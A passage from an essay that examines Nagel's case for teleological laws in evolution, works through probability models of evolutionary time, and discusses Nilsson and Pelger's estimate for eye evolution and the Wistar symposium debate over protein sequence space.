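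Sober objects that some connections may have no explanation. When a hammer hits your thumb and you feel pain, scientists can fill in the steps between the two, but at some point a physical event may produce a mental one with nothing in between. Physicists accept that their fundamental laws have no deeper explanation, so Sober sees no reason to rule this out for the mind. Nagel writes on page 22 that "All explanations come to an end somewhere", but he thinks that a bare link between brains and experience is too early a place to stop.

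### Nagel's restatement

*The Core of "Mind and Cosmos"* (2013), Nagel's short summary of his case in the New York Times, bases the argument on consciousness. Physical science describes the structure and behaviour of organisms but leaves out their experiences. Since evolution produced organisms that have experiences, he argues, it must be more than a physical process. He rejects the alternatives of identifying experience with something physical, denying that it exists, calling it a fluke or appealing to God.

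The summary does not repeat Nagel's doubts about mutations and geological time, so it gives Godfrey-Smith no figure. Leaving them out probably helps Nagel. In *Nagel's "Mind and Cosmos"*, a reviewer at The Brains Blog thought that the book deserved a kinder reception than it got, but still counted its intuitions about probability among its weak points. Orr rejects those intuitions outright, but says that scientists shouldn't be shocked by the suggestion that present science may be unable to solve the problem of mind and brain.

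### Where time matters again

Nagel considers one way to explain consciousness while leaving the standard account of evolution almost intact. On page 60, in a passage he credits partly to the philosopher Sharon Street, he supposes that consciousness is inseparable from the kind of physical organisation that natural selection favours in animals. Selection for that organisation would then also be selection for conscious creatures. He says this would "go a long way" towards explaining why conscious life exists. This is a large concession, because it would supply much of the connection his rule requires without any teleology.

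Nagel has two reservations about this answer to the argument from explanation. It would leave the link between brains and experience as a brute fact, and it would rely on "the large assumption" that physical processes could make the right organisms likely enough in geological time. Unlike the argument from explanation, the second reservation depends on time.

Nagel also does not think the problem is solved by panpsychism, the view that even the basic constituents of the world have some mental aspect. Panpsychism might help to explain why a finished brain is conscious, but he admits on page 64 that it makes it no easier to see where life came from or how evolution got enough viable mutations. Partly for this reason, he is drawn to teleological laws, which would make the steps towards conscious life more probable than physics alone does.

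## What a teleological law would be and how much time it would save

Nagel arrives at teleological laws by combining possible explanations (pp. 54–59). He pairs each of two kinds of constitutive explanation with each of three kinds of historical explanation, which makes six options.

A constitutive explanation can be reductive or emergent. The reductive option is panpsychism, in which the mental aspects of tiny bits of matter make up a mind. On the emergent option, matter has no mental aspect until it reaches a certain level of organisation, when experience appears as something new. *Mind and Life* (Zwick, 2015) describes the weaknesses Nagel sees in each. Panpsychism requires simple things to have mental properties that nobody can observe, and it is hard to see how these would combine into a single mind. Under emergence, experience appears without any precursor, which looks like magic. Nagel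 prefers panpsychism, although he admits on page 62 that it has "only the form of an explanation without any content". Zwick prefers emergence, because there is no scientific evidence that simple things have experiences.

A historical explanation can be causal, intentional or teleological.

| | Causal | Intentional | Teleological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive | Ordinary laws and chance happen to arrange partly mental matter into conscious creatures | A designer arranges it | Some laws favour the steps towards that arrangement |
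| Emergent | Ordinary laws and chance happen to produce brains, and experience appears with them | A designer produces the brains | Some laws favour the steps towards such brains |

Nagel concedes that panpsychism does not help with a shortage of time. It could help only if the mental aspects of atoms affected how the atoms move, and he does not specify any such effects. A designer could supply any missing mutations, but according to a review in Law & Liberty, Nagel avoids this explanation because he wants a secular theory and finds intervention in nature inelegant.

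### Nagel's two conditions

Nagel says natural teleology would require that the laws of physics not be fully deterministic, so that the present state of the universe leaves several next states open, presumably each with its own probability. Some of those next states would also have to be much more probable than physics alone makes them, "simply because they are on the path toward a certain outcome" (pages 92–93).

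A teleological law differs from an ordinary bias in that it makes an outcome more likely because of what that outcome leads to. Carbon atoms bond easily with one another, which is useful for life, but they do so just as easily in a lump of coal. Under a teleological law, a bond would be more likely to form where it led towards living things than where it didn't, even if the atoms and their surroundings were otherwise alike. The physicist Sean Carroll stresses that Nagel means this as a fundamental fact about nature, not just a convenient way of describing large systems whose parts obey ordinary physics.

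On every account of evolution, the present state of life limits what can evolve next. *Nagel's Neoaristotelian Teleology* (2012), a blog post, points out that some mammals took to the air and others returned to the sea, but those that returned never grew gills. Nagel adds that evolution favors some of the possible next steps over others. The post calls this a plausible picture of the history of life, but questions whether it makes sense without a divine intention behind it.

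Nagel takes the idea from the philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan, whose chapter "What Would Teleological Causation Be?" appeared in Hawthorne's *Metaphysical Essays* (2006). They start from Aristotle, for whom the end of an acorn is to become an oak. Someone who knows that end, and a little about the conditions acorns need, can predict a lot about how one will sprout. Hawthorne and Nolan think calling an end a cause seems less odd if we count as a cause anything that belongs in the answer to a "why" question. If someone asks why a rabbit runs from a fox, we can sensibly answer that it seeks to stay alive.

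The rabbit has a brain, however, and natural selection can explain why its brain makes it run. Neither a brain nor natural selection can explain why a molecule in a lifeless sea would change in a way that leads towards rabbits.

### How a law could favour a distant outcome

Nagel writes that teleological laws would favour steps on paths with a higher "velocity" towards certain outcomes. He pictures a state space, in which each possible condition of a system is a point and each possible history is a path between points. A path has a high velocity if it approaches the outcome quickly.

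He doesn't say how to measure the approach. Resemblance to the outcome would be a poor measure, because the quickest route may include a detour. A hiker who only ever walks uphill will usually end up on a small hill near the start, not on the highest mountain. A better measure is the chance that ordinary physics gives a state of eventually leading to the outcome. Call that chance h. A teleological law could then be

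new probability of a step from x to y = old probability × h(y)/h(x).

If a step would double the chance of eventually reaching conscious life, the law makes that step twice as likely. Steps into dead ends become impossible. The new probabilities still add up to one, because h(x) is the average of h(y) over all possible next steps. Mathematicians use the same formula to describe how a random process behaves in the cases where it reaches a given end.

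This removes much of the mystery about how the future could influence the present. The formula contains only the present state and the possible next states, each of which already has a value of h, so nothing has to travel back in time. The law is extremely complicated, though, because the value of h for a warm pond, for example, depends on everything that might happen to its contents over the next few billion years, including asteroid impacts. Nagel seems to hope for a simpler law, since he also describes his laws as laws of self-organisation. But a simple law that favoured organisation in general might produce more snowflakes and hurricanes rather than more minds.

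Nagel's proposal also needs physics to involve real chance. As Yates notes, he has to assume that prior physical conditions don't determine which mutations occur. If they did, only one next state would be possible, so a teleological law could make no difference to what happens, and any tendency towards life would have to lie in how the universe began.

### An illustration of the time saved

The time such a law would save depends mainly on what happens when a step fails. The figures below are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many steps led to conscious animals or how likely each step was.

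Suppose evolution has to take n steps in order and never loses one. If each step has a chance u of happening in any generation, it takes 1/u generations on average, and all n steps take n/u. A law that makes every step b times as likely cuts the wait by a factor of b, to n/(bu). In the earlier example of 10,000 animals, a particular useful change took an average of 250,000 generations to appear and escape early loss. Fifty such changes in a row would take 12.5 million generations, and doubling the chance of each would halve that. If useful mutations were a trillion times too rare, the law would have to make them a trillion times as likely to make up for it.

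Even a law that strong would not remove all of the delay if it acted only on mutation, because each variant would still have to spread. In the population of 10,000, spreading takes about 2,000 generations. If the right mutation always appeared at once, the total would drop from 252,000 generations to 2,000, a factor of 126. In a population of a million, the mutation takes 2,500 generations to appear and 2,900 to spread, so the same law would save less than half the time.

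The saving is much larger if steps can be undone. Imagine a path of 50 steps on which each move goes either one step forward or one step back, except at the start, where the only way is forward. Let p be the chance of a forward move, q the chance of a backward one, and Eₖ the expected number of moves needed to get from step k to the next. One move is always needed. With chance q it goes the wrong way, and the process then has to get back to step k and try again. So

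Eₖ = 1 + q(Eₖ₋₁ + Eₖ), or Eₖ = (1 + qEₖ₋₁)/p.

E₀ is 1, and adding up all the values from E₀ to E₄₉ gives the length of the whole journey.

| Chance that a move goes forward | Expected moves to complete 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 7.7 billion |
| 0.5 | 2,500 |
| 0.6 | about 238 |

When the chance of a forward move is 0.4, each step takes roughly one and a half times as long as the one before. Getting from step 1 to step 2 takes 4 moves on average, but the last step takes about 2.6 billion. Raising the chance from 0.4 to 0.6 makes a forward move only one and a half times more likely, but it makes the journey about 32 million times shorter. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the journey about ten times shorter.

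Natural selection produces the same forward bias wherever the intermediate stages are useful. Suppose each copy of a variant gives its carrier an advantage s, and mutations in both directions are equally common. The standard formula for the chance of fixation then gives odds of about e^(4Ns) to 1 that a population of N animals will move forward rather than back. With 10,000 animals, an advantage of one part in a hundred thousand makes a forward move 60 per cent likely. An advantage of 1 per cent gives odds of e⁴⁰⁰ to 1, so the population will practically never go back.

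A teleological law would therefore save little time if the stages on the path were useful. It would save more if they were useless, and most if they were harmful. But if a stage carried a disadvantage of 1 per cent, those enormous odds would work against it, and a bias in mutation alone could hardly spread such a variant through the whole population. The law would also have to affect which animals live and breed, or supply the next mutation before the harmful one died out.

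The path with a forward chance of 0.4 also shows why a successful history is poor evidence of such a law. Nearly all of its 7.7 billion moves occur in attempts that fall back to the beginning, and only about one attempt in 1.3 billion reaches the end. A successful attempt takes only about 226 moves on average. Away from the beginning, about 60 per cent of those moves go forward, as the formula with h predicts. Anyone living at the end of the path would look back on a fairly quick and steady advance, whether luck or a law produced it.

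Yates suggests that a teleological law is supposed to answer Nagel's argument from explanation because the laws would be as they are in order to produce conscious creatures. A law that aimed at consciousness itself would remove the coincidence even if it saved hardly any time. Saving time alone would not answer the argument, because a law that favoured a certain kind of brain for its shape might save billions of years and still leave that brain's consciousness unexplained.

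### Pebbles on a beach

The philosopher Roger White argues that the improbability of life gives us no reason to look for a law that favours it. In *Does origins of life research rest on a mistake?* (2007) he observes that scientists are almost certain that life didn't arise merely by chance, and were certain before they had another theory. The blog post *The Origin of Life, Chance, and a Biased Kosmos* (2012) notes that White mentions conversations with Nagel, who cites White's paper.

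White starts from a rule of probability that Knab sets out in detail in *Origins of Life Research Does Not Rest on a Mistake*. An event counts against the hypothesis of chance only if it is more likely when that hypothesis is false. If pebbles on a beach lie in order of size, we suspect that something physical sorted them, because waves can easily move small and large stones differently. If they form a smiling stick figure, we suspect a person. If they are scattered with no pattern, we suspect neither, even though that exact scatter was just as improbable as the figure.

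White calls a bias non-intentional if it comes from impersonal laws and the properties of matter. He thinks self-reproducing molecules stand out only because they can lead to something marvellous, a world of living creatures. He sees no reason why impersonal laws should favour marvellous outcomes any more than chance does. He concludes that unless we suspect someone made life on purpose, we should be content to regard it as a very improbable accident.

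Knab replies that evidence can point to a bias before anybody can explain it. Suppose someone shook up 1,000 bags of the molecules common on the early Earth, and 900 of the bags produced self-reproducing molecules. Nobody would call that luck, even without a theory of why it happened. The argument is convincing, but it depends on repeated trials, and we know of only one case of life.

Knab's example of a coin shows how much that matters. The coin is either fair or a natural object with an unknown bias, and every possible bias is equally likely. One head has a probability of 1/2 either way, so it favours neither possibility. Two heads have a probability of 1/4 if the coin is fair and 1/3 if it is natural, so they count slightly against fairness. Ten heads would favour the natural coin by about 93 to 1. Life on ten planets out of ten, with a separate origin on each, would be strong evidence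 in the same way.

Knab also tries to find repeated evidence inside a single molecule. In his model, nature types on a keyboard of 26 letters, and each letter stands for a kind of molecule. A string with many repeated letters is more likely if some keys are easier to hit than others. Since DNA repeats the same few parts, Knab concludes that blind bias explains it better than chance does.

However, this shows only that some ingredients were more available than others. DNA uses four letters, and if we repeat Knab's calculation with a keyboard that has only those four, his example of a 22-letter stretch of DNA favours chance by about 8 to 1. His model also leaves out the order of a molecule's parts, which largely determines whether the molecule can copy itself.

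Knab's other reply doesn't depend on repetition. Suppose a natural die with a quintillion sides is either fair or certain to land on one particular side, and we give each of these possibilities the same weight. If it lands on 42, the hypothesis that it was bound to land on 42 becomes a quintillion times more likely than the hypothesis that it was fair. Knab argues that, in the same way, we should think life was most likely bound to appear, or nearly so, and try to find out why.

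This depends entirely on not assuming at the outset that fairness is more likely, since the same reasoning would apply whatever number came up. Knab has a point that we have much less experience with the origins of life than with dice, so we can't assume chance is the default. But his argument supports any hypothesis that makes life probable, including ordinary chemistry, so it gives no special support to teleology.

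### Value without an agent

In his reply to White, quoted in Goodreads' *Mind & Cosmos Quotes*, Nagel agrees that an unspecified bias would not make life more likely. He says that a teleological law would have to be "restrictive in what it makes likely". Such laws of nature would be "biased toward the marvelous", favouring outcomes that no one intends but that increase value by opening up new possibilities.

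A law that guaranteed life would make life probable, but the law itself could still be improbable. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely laws, each guaranteeing a different outcome, and only one guarantees life. The chance of life is then one in 1,000, the same as if the outcome were picked at random. Nagel needs a reason to think a law favouring life is more likely than any of the alternatives, and he offers value as the reason. Lott (2014), in *Explaining Value*, reads him as making value the goal that explains why living things evolved.

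White had already rejected that reason. He thinks that even if life is objectively valuable, its value could only influence what an agent does. The philosopher John Leslie disagrees. In books including *Universes* (1989), he defends the ancient idea that the world exists because it is good that it should, and that this ethical need is enough to produce the world without anyone acting on it.

Leslie's idea has some appeal as an explanation of why anything exists, because no ordinary cause could explain that. It is less appealing for mutations, which copying errors and radiation already cause. It is also unclear why something that can create a universe for the sake of its value should need three billion years to produce an animal that can enjoy it. The delay is less of a problem for Nagel, whose laws would only shift the odds. But conscious animals also suffer, and a law that favoured value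 might not favour an animal whose life was mostly pain. Nagel would have to say whether the goal is consciousness or a good life for conscious creatures.

Tugby's *Teleology* gives an account of real goals in nature that doesn't start from value. It traces many cases of goal-directedness to powers, the capacities of things, such as salt's capacity to dissolve in water, which needs no agent to direct it. But salt dissolves as soon as it is put in water, while a power to become conscious would have to guide a long series of different organisms, nearly all of which died before there was any consciousness. It isn't obvious what would have had that power all along.

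### Extinctions and losses

Evolution has often moved away from complexity. Cave fish have lost their eyes, tapeworms have lost their guts, and myxozoans, tiny parasites related to jellyfish, have lost their nervous systems. Most species that ever lived are extinct. Bacteria have thrived for billions of years without showing any sign of evolving minds.

None of this refutes a law that only changes probabilities. On the 50-step path with a forward chance of 0.6, about 94 of the 238 moves go backwards. But selection explains the losses at least as well. An eye takes a lot of energy to build and is useless in the dark, so a fish in a cave may do better without one. A follower of Nagel can only say that this was one of the backward moves the law allows.

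The appearance of more complex creatures over time does not require a forward bias either. Life began near the lowest level of complexity at which it can exist, so it had more room to become complex than to become simpler. Even if forward and backward moves are equally likely, the 50-step process will be about 40 steps from the start, on average, after 2,500 moves if nothing stops it at step 50. To support a teleological law, we would need to find more moves towards complexity than this lower limit and natural selection would together produce.

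### Whether the law would show up in physics

Nagel's teleological laws would have to change physics, although he presents them as an addition to it. Probabilities add up to one, so making some next states more likely makes others less likely. Suppose quantum theory gives an atom a 50 per cent chance of decaying within an hour, and a teleological law raises this to 60 per cent because the decay would cause a useful mutation. Quantum theory would then be wrong about that atom. Nagel could avoid the conflict if physics left several states open without giving them probabilities, but he assumes that it gives them probabilities.

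Physicists have measured many of these probabilities very precisely and found no sign of a goal. However, they have mostly studied simple systems, such as radioactive samples and colliding particles, which aren't on the way to becoming alive. A law that acted only in cells, or in the chemistry that led to them, might not have shown up in those measurements.

A weak bias could also be hard to notice and still save a lot of time. It takes about 100 moves to tell a forward chance of 0.6 from one of 0.5 with reasonable confidence, and about 10,000 to tell 0.51 from 0.5. Yet a chance of 0.51 would reduce the wait on the 50-step path from 2,500 moves to about 1,420, and on a path of 5,000 steps from 25 million to about 249,000.

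Testing for a stronger bias in a single mutation would be fairly easy. If a change occurs once in a hundred million copies, a billion copies should contain about 10. If a law doubled the rate, there would be about 20, and luck alone would produce that many only about once in 300 trials. Bacterial cultures easily reach a billion cells. But the experimenter has to know which mutation to count, and Nagel doesn't name any. Experiments on directed mutation look for changes that help the organism in its present conditions, whereas Nagel's law would favour changes that lead towards a distant outcome, whether or not they help now.

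## How long an eye takes to evolve

A teleological law would save little time on a path where every stage is already useful, and the usual example of such a path is the eye. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) calculated that natural selection could turn a flat patch of light-sensitive cells into an eye with a focused lens in fewer than 400,000 generations. People cite this calculation most often against the claim that evolution had too little time, and Godfrey-Smith had models like it in mind when he complained that Nagel ignored the figures.

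Dan-Eric Nilsson, a neurobiologist at Lund University in Sweden, told The New York Times (2026) that he made the calculation because creationists annoyed him by saying that an eye would need many billions of years to evolve. "It's not precise in any way at all," he said, but he thinks it shows that there was plenty of time.

### From a flat patch to a lens

The model starts with a circular patch of light-sensitive cells, with dark pigment behind and around it and a transparent protective layer on top. Each cell receives light from almost every direction above it, so the patch can detect that it is getting darker but not where the shadow is.

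If the patch sinks into a pit, the rim blocks some of the light. Each cell then receives light from a narrower range of directions, and the range differs from cell to cell. Even a shallow dent helps a little. Until the pit is as deep as it is wide, deepening it is the quickest way to improve spatial resolution, the amount of detail the eye can pick out. After that, narrowing the opening works better. In a pit 0.1 millimetres deep and 0.1 millimetres wide, a cell at the bottom receives light from a cone about 53 degrees across. If the opening shrinks to a quarter of that width, the cone narrows to about 14 degrees.

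However, the smaller opening lets in only a sixteenth of the light. Light arrives as separate photons, and when too few arrive, random variation in their number hides the differences between parts of a scene. A pinhole eye therefore reaches a point where it can't improve.

A lens avoids this problem because it gathers light through a wide opening and bends it towards one spot. In the model, the lens begins as a slight local increase in the refractive index (a measure of how strongly a material bends light) of the transparent material in the pit. At first it only slightly reduces the blur. It then becomes rounder and denser, especially at its centre, and moves to the middle of the eye. Its focal length shortens until it equals the distance to the retina (the layer of light-sensitive cells), which makes the image sharp.

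### The number of generations

Nilsson and Pelger measured the whole path in steps of 1 per cent. A step might lengthen one part of the eye by 1 per cent, or raise the concentration of protein in the lens by that much. They counted 1,829 steps, and

1.01^1,829 ≈ 80,129,540.

The total change is equivalent to stretching a single length to about 80 million times its original size, or doubling it about 26 times. No part of the eye grows that much, because different steps change different parts.

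To convert steps into generations, they used a standard formula from animal and plant breeding:

R = h² × i × V × m.

R is the change in a trait per generation and m is the trait's average. V, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the average. The selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the parents differ from the population as a whole. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. Nilsson and Pelger set h² at 0.50 and both i and V at 0.01.

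Suppose the average pit is 1 millimetre deep. The standard deviation is then 0.01 millimetres, and the animals that breed have pits 0.0001 millimetres deeper than average. Their young keep half of that, 0.00005 millimetres, which is 0.005 per cent of the depth. At this rate, the number of generations for the whole path is

n = 1,829 × ln(1.01) / ln(1.00005) ≈ 363,992,

or about 199 generations for each step. Small aquatic animals often breed once a year, so for them this means about 364,000 years.

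Two of the three inputs are pessimistic. A selection intensity of 0.01 is roughly what would result if only the animal with the shallowest pit in every 300 failed to breed. A coefficient of variation of 0.01 is low, since human height varies about four times as much. The calculation also assumes the steps happen one after another, although a pit could deepen while its lens was forming. The heritability of 0.50 isn't pessimistic, and neither is the assumption that selection favours sharper vision in every generation.

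### A calculation, not a simulation

Many writers have called this a computer simulation of evolution. Richard Dawkins, in *River Out of Eden* (1995), described a computer model that changed at random and kept only the improvements. The mathematician David Berlinski, one of the critics Nagel recommends, asked Nilsson about this and quoted Nilsson's reply in *A Scientific Scandal* (2003) that the paper was "not based on computer simulation of eye evolution".

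Nilsson and Pelger used optics to find a good route for the eye's evolution, measured its length and divided by an assumed rate of change. They did not simulate a population of eyes or random mutations. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* describes this correctly, but the BioNumbers database entry *Number of generations, under selection for improved visual acuity* still quotes a 2006 review in *Science* that calls the model a simulation. The calculation assumes that random changes find the route, whereas a simulation could have tested this.

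Berlinski was right about that, and he also complains fairly that the paper doesn't show how Nilsson and Pelger got 1,829. Some of his other objections are weaker. He doubts that the benefit of slightly better vision would outweigh the disadvantages of rebuilding the skull, but box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and no skull. There is also evidence from living animals that the benefits of better eyes can outweigh the disadvantages. WFIU's *Are eyes evolving?* (2024) reports that biologists found natural selection favouring better eyes in *Daphnia*, a tiny crustacean. Berlinski says he has no idea why Nilsson and Pelger match steps to generations as they do, although his own exposition includes the breeding formula they used.

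Berlinski's main objection is that the model leaves out chance. He compares the evolution of an eye to changing the word "at" into "do" with letters drawn at random from an urn, which he says takes 676 changes on average (26 × 26). That figure assumes both letters must come up right together. If "ao" is already an improvement, selection keeps the "o", and the average wait is 26 draws for each letter, or 52 in all. Changing the shape of an eye is easier still, because it doesn't need one exact change. But selection needs variation to work on, and Berlinski is right that the model simply assumes it.

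### Where the variation comes from

Nagel's complaint that Dawkins takes the necessary changes in DNA for granted also applies to Nilsson and Pelger, because their formula keeps variation constant for 364,000 generations. The whole path covers roughly 1,800 standard deviations, and almost every animal in a population lies within three or four of the average. The initial variation would soon run out, so nearly all the change would have to come from new mutations.

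We can estimate whether mutation can supply variation fast enough. In laboratory animals such as fruit flies, the variance that new mutations add to a trait each generation is typically about a thousandth of the variance caused by differences in the environment. Genetic drift removes a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of the inherited variance per generation, where Nₑ is the effective population size. The gain and the loss balance when the inherited variance is 2Nₑ × 0.001 times the environmental variance. A heritability of 0.50 means that the two variances are equal, so an effective population of about 500 would be enough. The real number would be higher because some of these mutations do harm elsewhere in the body. Nobody can measure the mutation rate of a Precambrian eye, but many small sea animals live in populations of millions.

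Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, attributes this steady supply of variation to the many genes that influence how an eye's cells multiply and grow, and therefore its shape. These genes make the variation in a population "virtually continuous". Studies of living animals support this. *Genetic Variants Associated With Human Eye Size* identified 32 genetic variants linked to eye size and put its heritability at 0.42, not far below the model's 0.50.

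The evidence from fish is less clear. *Genetic Architecture of Growth Traits in Turbot* found a heritability of 0.05 or less for eye diameter, but a coefficient of variation of about 25 per cent, 25 times what the model assumes. The formula multiplies the two numbers, so with a heritability of 0.05 turbot eyes would change two and a half times as fast as the model's. They would change more slowly than the model's only if the heritability were below 0.02, which the study doesn't rule out.

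Small changes in development can also produce very different eyes. *EyeVolve, a modular PYTHON based model for simulating developmental eye type diversification* describes a program based on how a fruit fly's eye develops. Changing a few settings, such as the spacing of the first light-sensitive cells, produces anything from a compound eye with many units to a single-chambered eye. But the program doesn't show which mutations would change those settings.

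### Photoreceptors and nerves

Nagel's complaint is stronger against the parts the model leaves out. Nilsson's 2009 paper lists four innovations that made good eyes possible: efficient light-sensitive molecules, dark pigment that lets a cell detect roughly where light comes from, folded membranes that hold more of those molecules, and focusing optics. The model starts with a patch that already has the first two and doesn't address the third.

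When a light-sensitive cell's field of view narrows from 180 degrees to 25, it catches 42 times fewer photons. Nilsson calculated that without heavily folded membranes in these cells, an image-forming eye couldn't tell the light and dark parts of a scene apart even in bright sunlight. The cells must therefore have improved along with the shape of the eye.

Animals detect light for vision with proteins called opsins. Nilsson accepts that these evolve differently from the eye's shape. Most changes to a protein's sequence are neutral or harmful, so selection has few useful ones to act on, and the protein's evolution depends heavily on which mutations happen to occur.

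Opsins evolved from existing proteins. They belong to a large family of proteins, most of which detect chemicals. An opsin holds a molecule made from vitamin A and sends a signal when light changes that molecule's shape, so it still works much like a chemical sensor. Genes are sometimes duplicated by accident, and one copy can take on a new job while the other keeps the old one. Some lens proteins also protect cells from stress, and dark pigments shielded cells from sunlight before any animal could see. This history makes the proteins of the eye less surprising, but we can't work out from it how long the right mutations took to appear without also knowing how common working sequences are among all the possible ones.

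The model also leaves out nerves and the brain. Sharper vision helps an animal only if it can act on what it sees. Nilsson (2022), in *The Evolution of Visual Roles*, says that the first eyes to form images had only a few pixels and helped animals find their way around. Seeing other animals came later and required entirely new kinds of processing, to separate objects from the background and identify them. Selection for sharper vision may therefore have come in bursts, as new uses for it appeared, instead of staying constant as the model assumes.

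### Later checks

In *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, Chang, Abalusi and colleagues describe a web tool they built that lets anyone vary the model's inputs and compare the result with the fossil record. Their preliminary analyses supported the original estimate, though they warn that the estimate covers only the geometry of an isolated eye.

Rhodes's undergraduate physics thesis, *Approximating the Evolution Time of the Eye* (2007), used a genetic algorithm, a program that mutates candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Rhodes concluded that a calculation like Nilsson and Pelger's underestimates the time by a factor of at least 5, and probably more, because it ignores routes that are only locally the best.

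The table adjusts the original figure for these criticisms, including Berlinski's suggestion that each step might add only half as much sharpness, which would double the number of steps.

| Assumptions | Generations |
|---|---|
| Nilsson and Pelger's own | 363,992 |
| Heritability of 0.42, as for human eye size | about 433,000 |
| Twice as many steps | about 728,000 |
| Rhodes's factor of 5 | about 1.8 million |
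| All three changes together | about 4.3 million |

Even 4.3 million years is short compared with the time available. In 2026 Nilsson and colleagues proposed that vertebrate eyes evolved from a single light-sensitive patch on top of the head of a burrowing animal, though other researchers have yet to test this. The New York Times dates that animal to about 560 million years ago, and the University of Sussex's *Sussex research shows humans descended from one-eyed ‘Cyclops’* dates it to around 600 million. Vertebrate fossils from 518 million years ago already show lenses and retinas. If the proposal is right, the change took at most 42 to 82 million years, or 115 to 225 times the 1994 estimate. The cells and nerves also had to improve in that time. This is an upper limit, so the eye could have evolved faster.

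Simulations of the kind Dawkins described now exist. In *Eye Evolution Simulation with a Genetic Algorithm*, Salas Machado, Castellanos and Lahoz-Beltra evolved a population of 100 "eyes" from a flat layer into a simple chamber with an opening, but each eye was only a grid of nine squares.

*What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025), which Nilsson co-authored, went much further. Its simulated animals began with one eye containing a single photoreceptor. Each animal learned a task during its life, and the next generation was based on those that did best. When the task was to tell food from poison, the animals had two forward-facing eyes with 225 photoreceptors each after 50 generations. In another experiment, only the pupil could change at first, and it shrank almost to a pinhole. Once the material in front of the retina could also evolve to bend light, performance dipped because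 the first random shapes were bad lenses. Selection then improved the lenses until they focused light, and the pupil widened again.

These generations don't correspond to years, and Tiwary and colleagues say they weren't trying to reproduce the historical timeline. Their work doesn't answer Nagel's complaint about DNA either. In their program, mutations change the eye directly, not through genes, and the program uses earlier successes to choose which combinations of changes to try next, which undirected mutation does not do.

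### Seeing and experience

The evidence on eye shape is good enough to conclude that it had time to evolve. Every stage improves vision a little, living eyes vary in heritable ways, and there would have been enough time even if the estimate were a hundred times too low. The evidence on opsins and nerves is weaker because nobody has produced a similar calculation for them.

None of this explains why there is something it is like to see. In Nilsson and Pelger's model, selection favours spatial resolution, which a camera also has, and the 1,829 steps would sharpen the image just as much whether or not the animal experienced anything. *Some Insights into the Inventiveness of Dinoflagellates* describes *Erythropsidinium*, a single-celled plankton organism with an elaborate camera-type eye. It has no brain or nerve cells, and few people would conclude from its eye that it has visual experiences.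 We have better reasons to think that many animals do, based on their brains and behaviour, but the model leaves both out.

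## How long it takes to find the right genetic sequence

Nilsson and Pelger could treat the shape of an eye as changing gradually. A protein is harder to treat that way because it depends on a sequence of letters in DNA, and one wrong letter can stop it working. To judge whether evolution had time to find the opsins, or the proteins that nerve cells need, we need to know how many possible sequences there are and how evolution searches through them.

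Sequence space is the set of all possible sequences of a given length. Proteins are built from 20 kinds of amino acids, so there are 20²⁵⁰, or about 10³²⁵, possible proteins that are 250 amino acids long. Some people have objected that evolution could never have searched so large a space, and the best-known version of this objection comes from a meeting of mathematicians and biologists at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia in April 1966.

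### The Wistar symposium

The meeting grew out of an argument at two picnics in Geneva the summer before, where a few mathematicians and physicists told two biologists that they doubted Darwin's theory. *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution* (Moorhead and Kaplan, 1967) contains the talks and the often bad-tempered discussions that followed.

Murray Eden, a professor of electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the 10³²⁵ possible proteins with the number that could ever have existed. He imagined a layer of cells one centimetre thick over the whole Earth, nearly a third of it protein, with every molecule replaced each second for 10 billion years. He gave the total as 10⁵² molecules in his talk and 10⁵⁵ in his working paper, and the second figure fits his assumptions better. Either number is a tiny fraction of 10³²⁵, yet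 it includes every useful protein that life has ever had.

Eden concluded that either useful proteins are so common that almost any chain of amino acids would have some function, or there are regular paths that lead to them. He doubted the first, partly because known proteins contain the 20 amino acids in similar proportions. He thought the second would require new natural laws, "physical, physico-chemical and biological". Nagel also wants new laws, but Eden's did not need to be teleological.

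Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, answered by comparing natural selection to the game of twenty questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one object from about a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Five answers are enough to identify one amino acid out of 20, so 1,250 answers would identify any protein of 250 amino acids. Wright admitted the analogy was imperfect but thought natural selection was far more like this game than like typing at random.

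The game works because each answer is useful by itself. Someone who only learned whether all 1,250 answers were right would have to guess. So Wright's reply depends on whether selection can favor a partly right sequence over a wrong one.

Eden said that Wright had misunderstood him and that his own worry was the length of the paths. His example was haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. It has two similar kinds of chain, alpha and beta, and he calculated that at least 120 single-letter mutations separate them. He estimated that the change would take about 2.7 million generations in a population of a million with selection favouring every step, which he called "a little large but not implausible". But he thought that evolution would have wandered instead of taking the shortest path, and that the real path must have been many powers of ten longer, though he had no estimate of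 how much longer.

This part of Eden's case is weak. The two chains separated more than 400 million years ago, so if a generation lasted about a year, the path could have been a hundred times longer and still have fitted into the time. Eden also treated the beta chain as a specified target, when some other useful chain might have worked just as well. The biochemist George Wald told the meeting that each such change seemed to take about 10 million years to become established in a species, and that he didn't see the problem because that much time was available.

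Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, a mathematician at the University of Paris, made a more interesting objection, based on two kinds of closeness. Two DNA sequences are close if changing a few letters turns one into the other, while two organisms are close if they are built and behave alike. Mutation acts on sequences but selection acts on organisms, so evolution can make gradual progress only if small changes in the sequence usually make small changes in the organism. Schützenberger saw no reason to expect this. When he made random changes to computer programs, the programs jammed, and he put the chance of getting anything meaningful at less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

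The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied that many single changes to an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) don't destroy it. Some only alter the acidity at which it works best, which could help an organism in a new environment. Schützenberger accepted the examples but wanted a general principle to explain them. The biologist Conrad Waddington, who was chairing, told him, "We are not interested in your computers!" Schützenberger replied that he was.

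Lewontin had the better evidence, because biologists can observe what happens when genes change instead of inferring it from computer programs. Geneticists have since found hundreds of variants of human haemoglobin that cause no illness. Schützenberger's question was still a good one, and part of the answer is physical. Unlike a computer program, a protein works because of how it folds, and swapping one amino acid for a similar one often leaves the fold almost unchanged.

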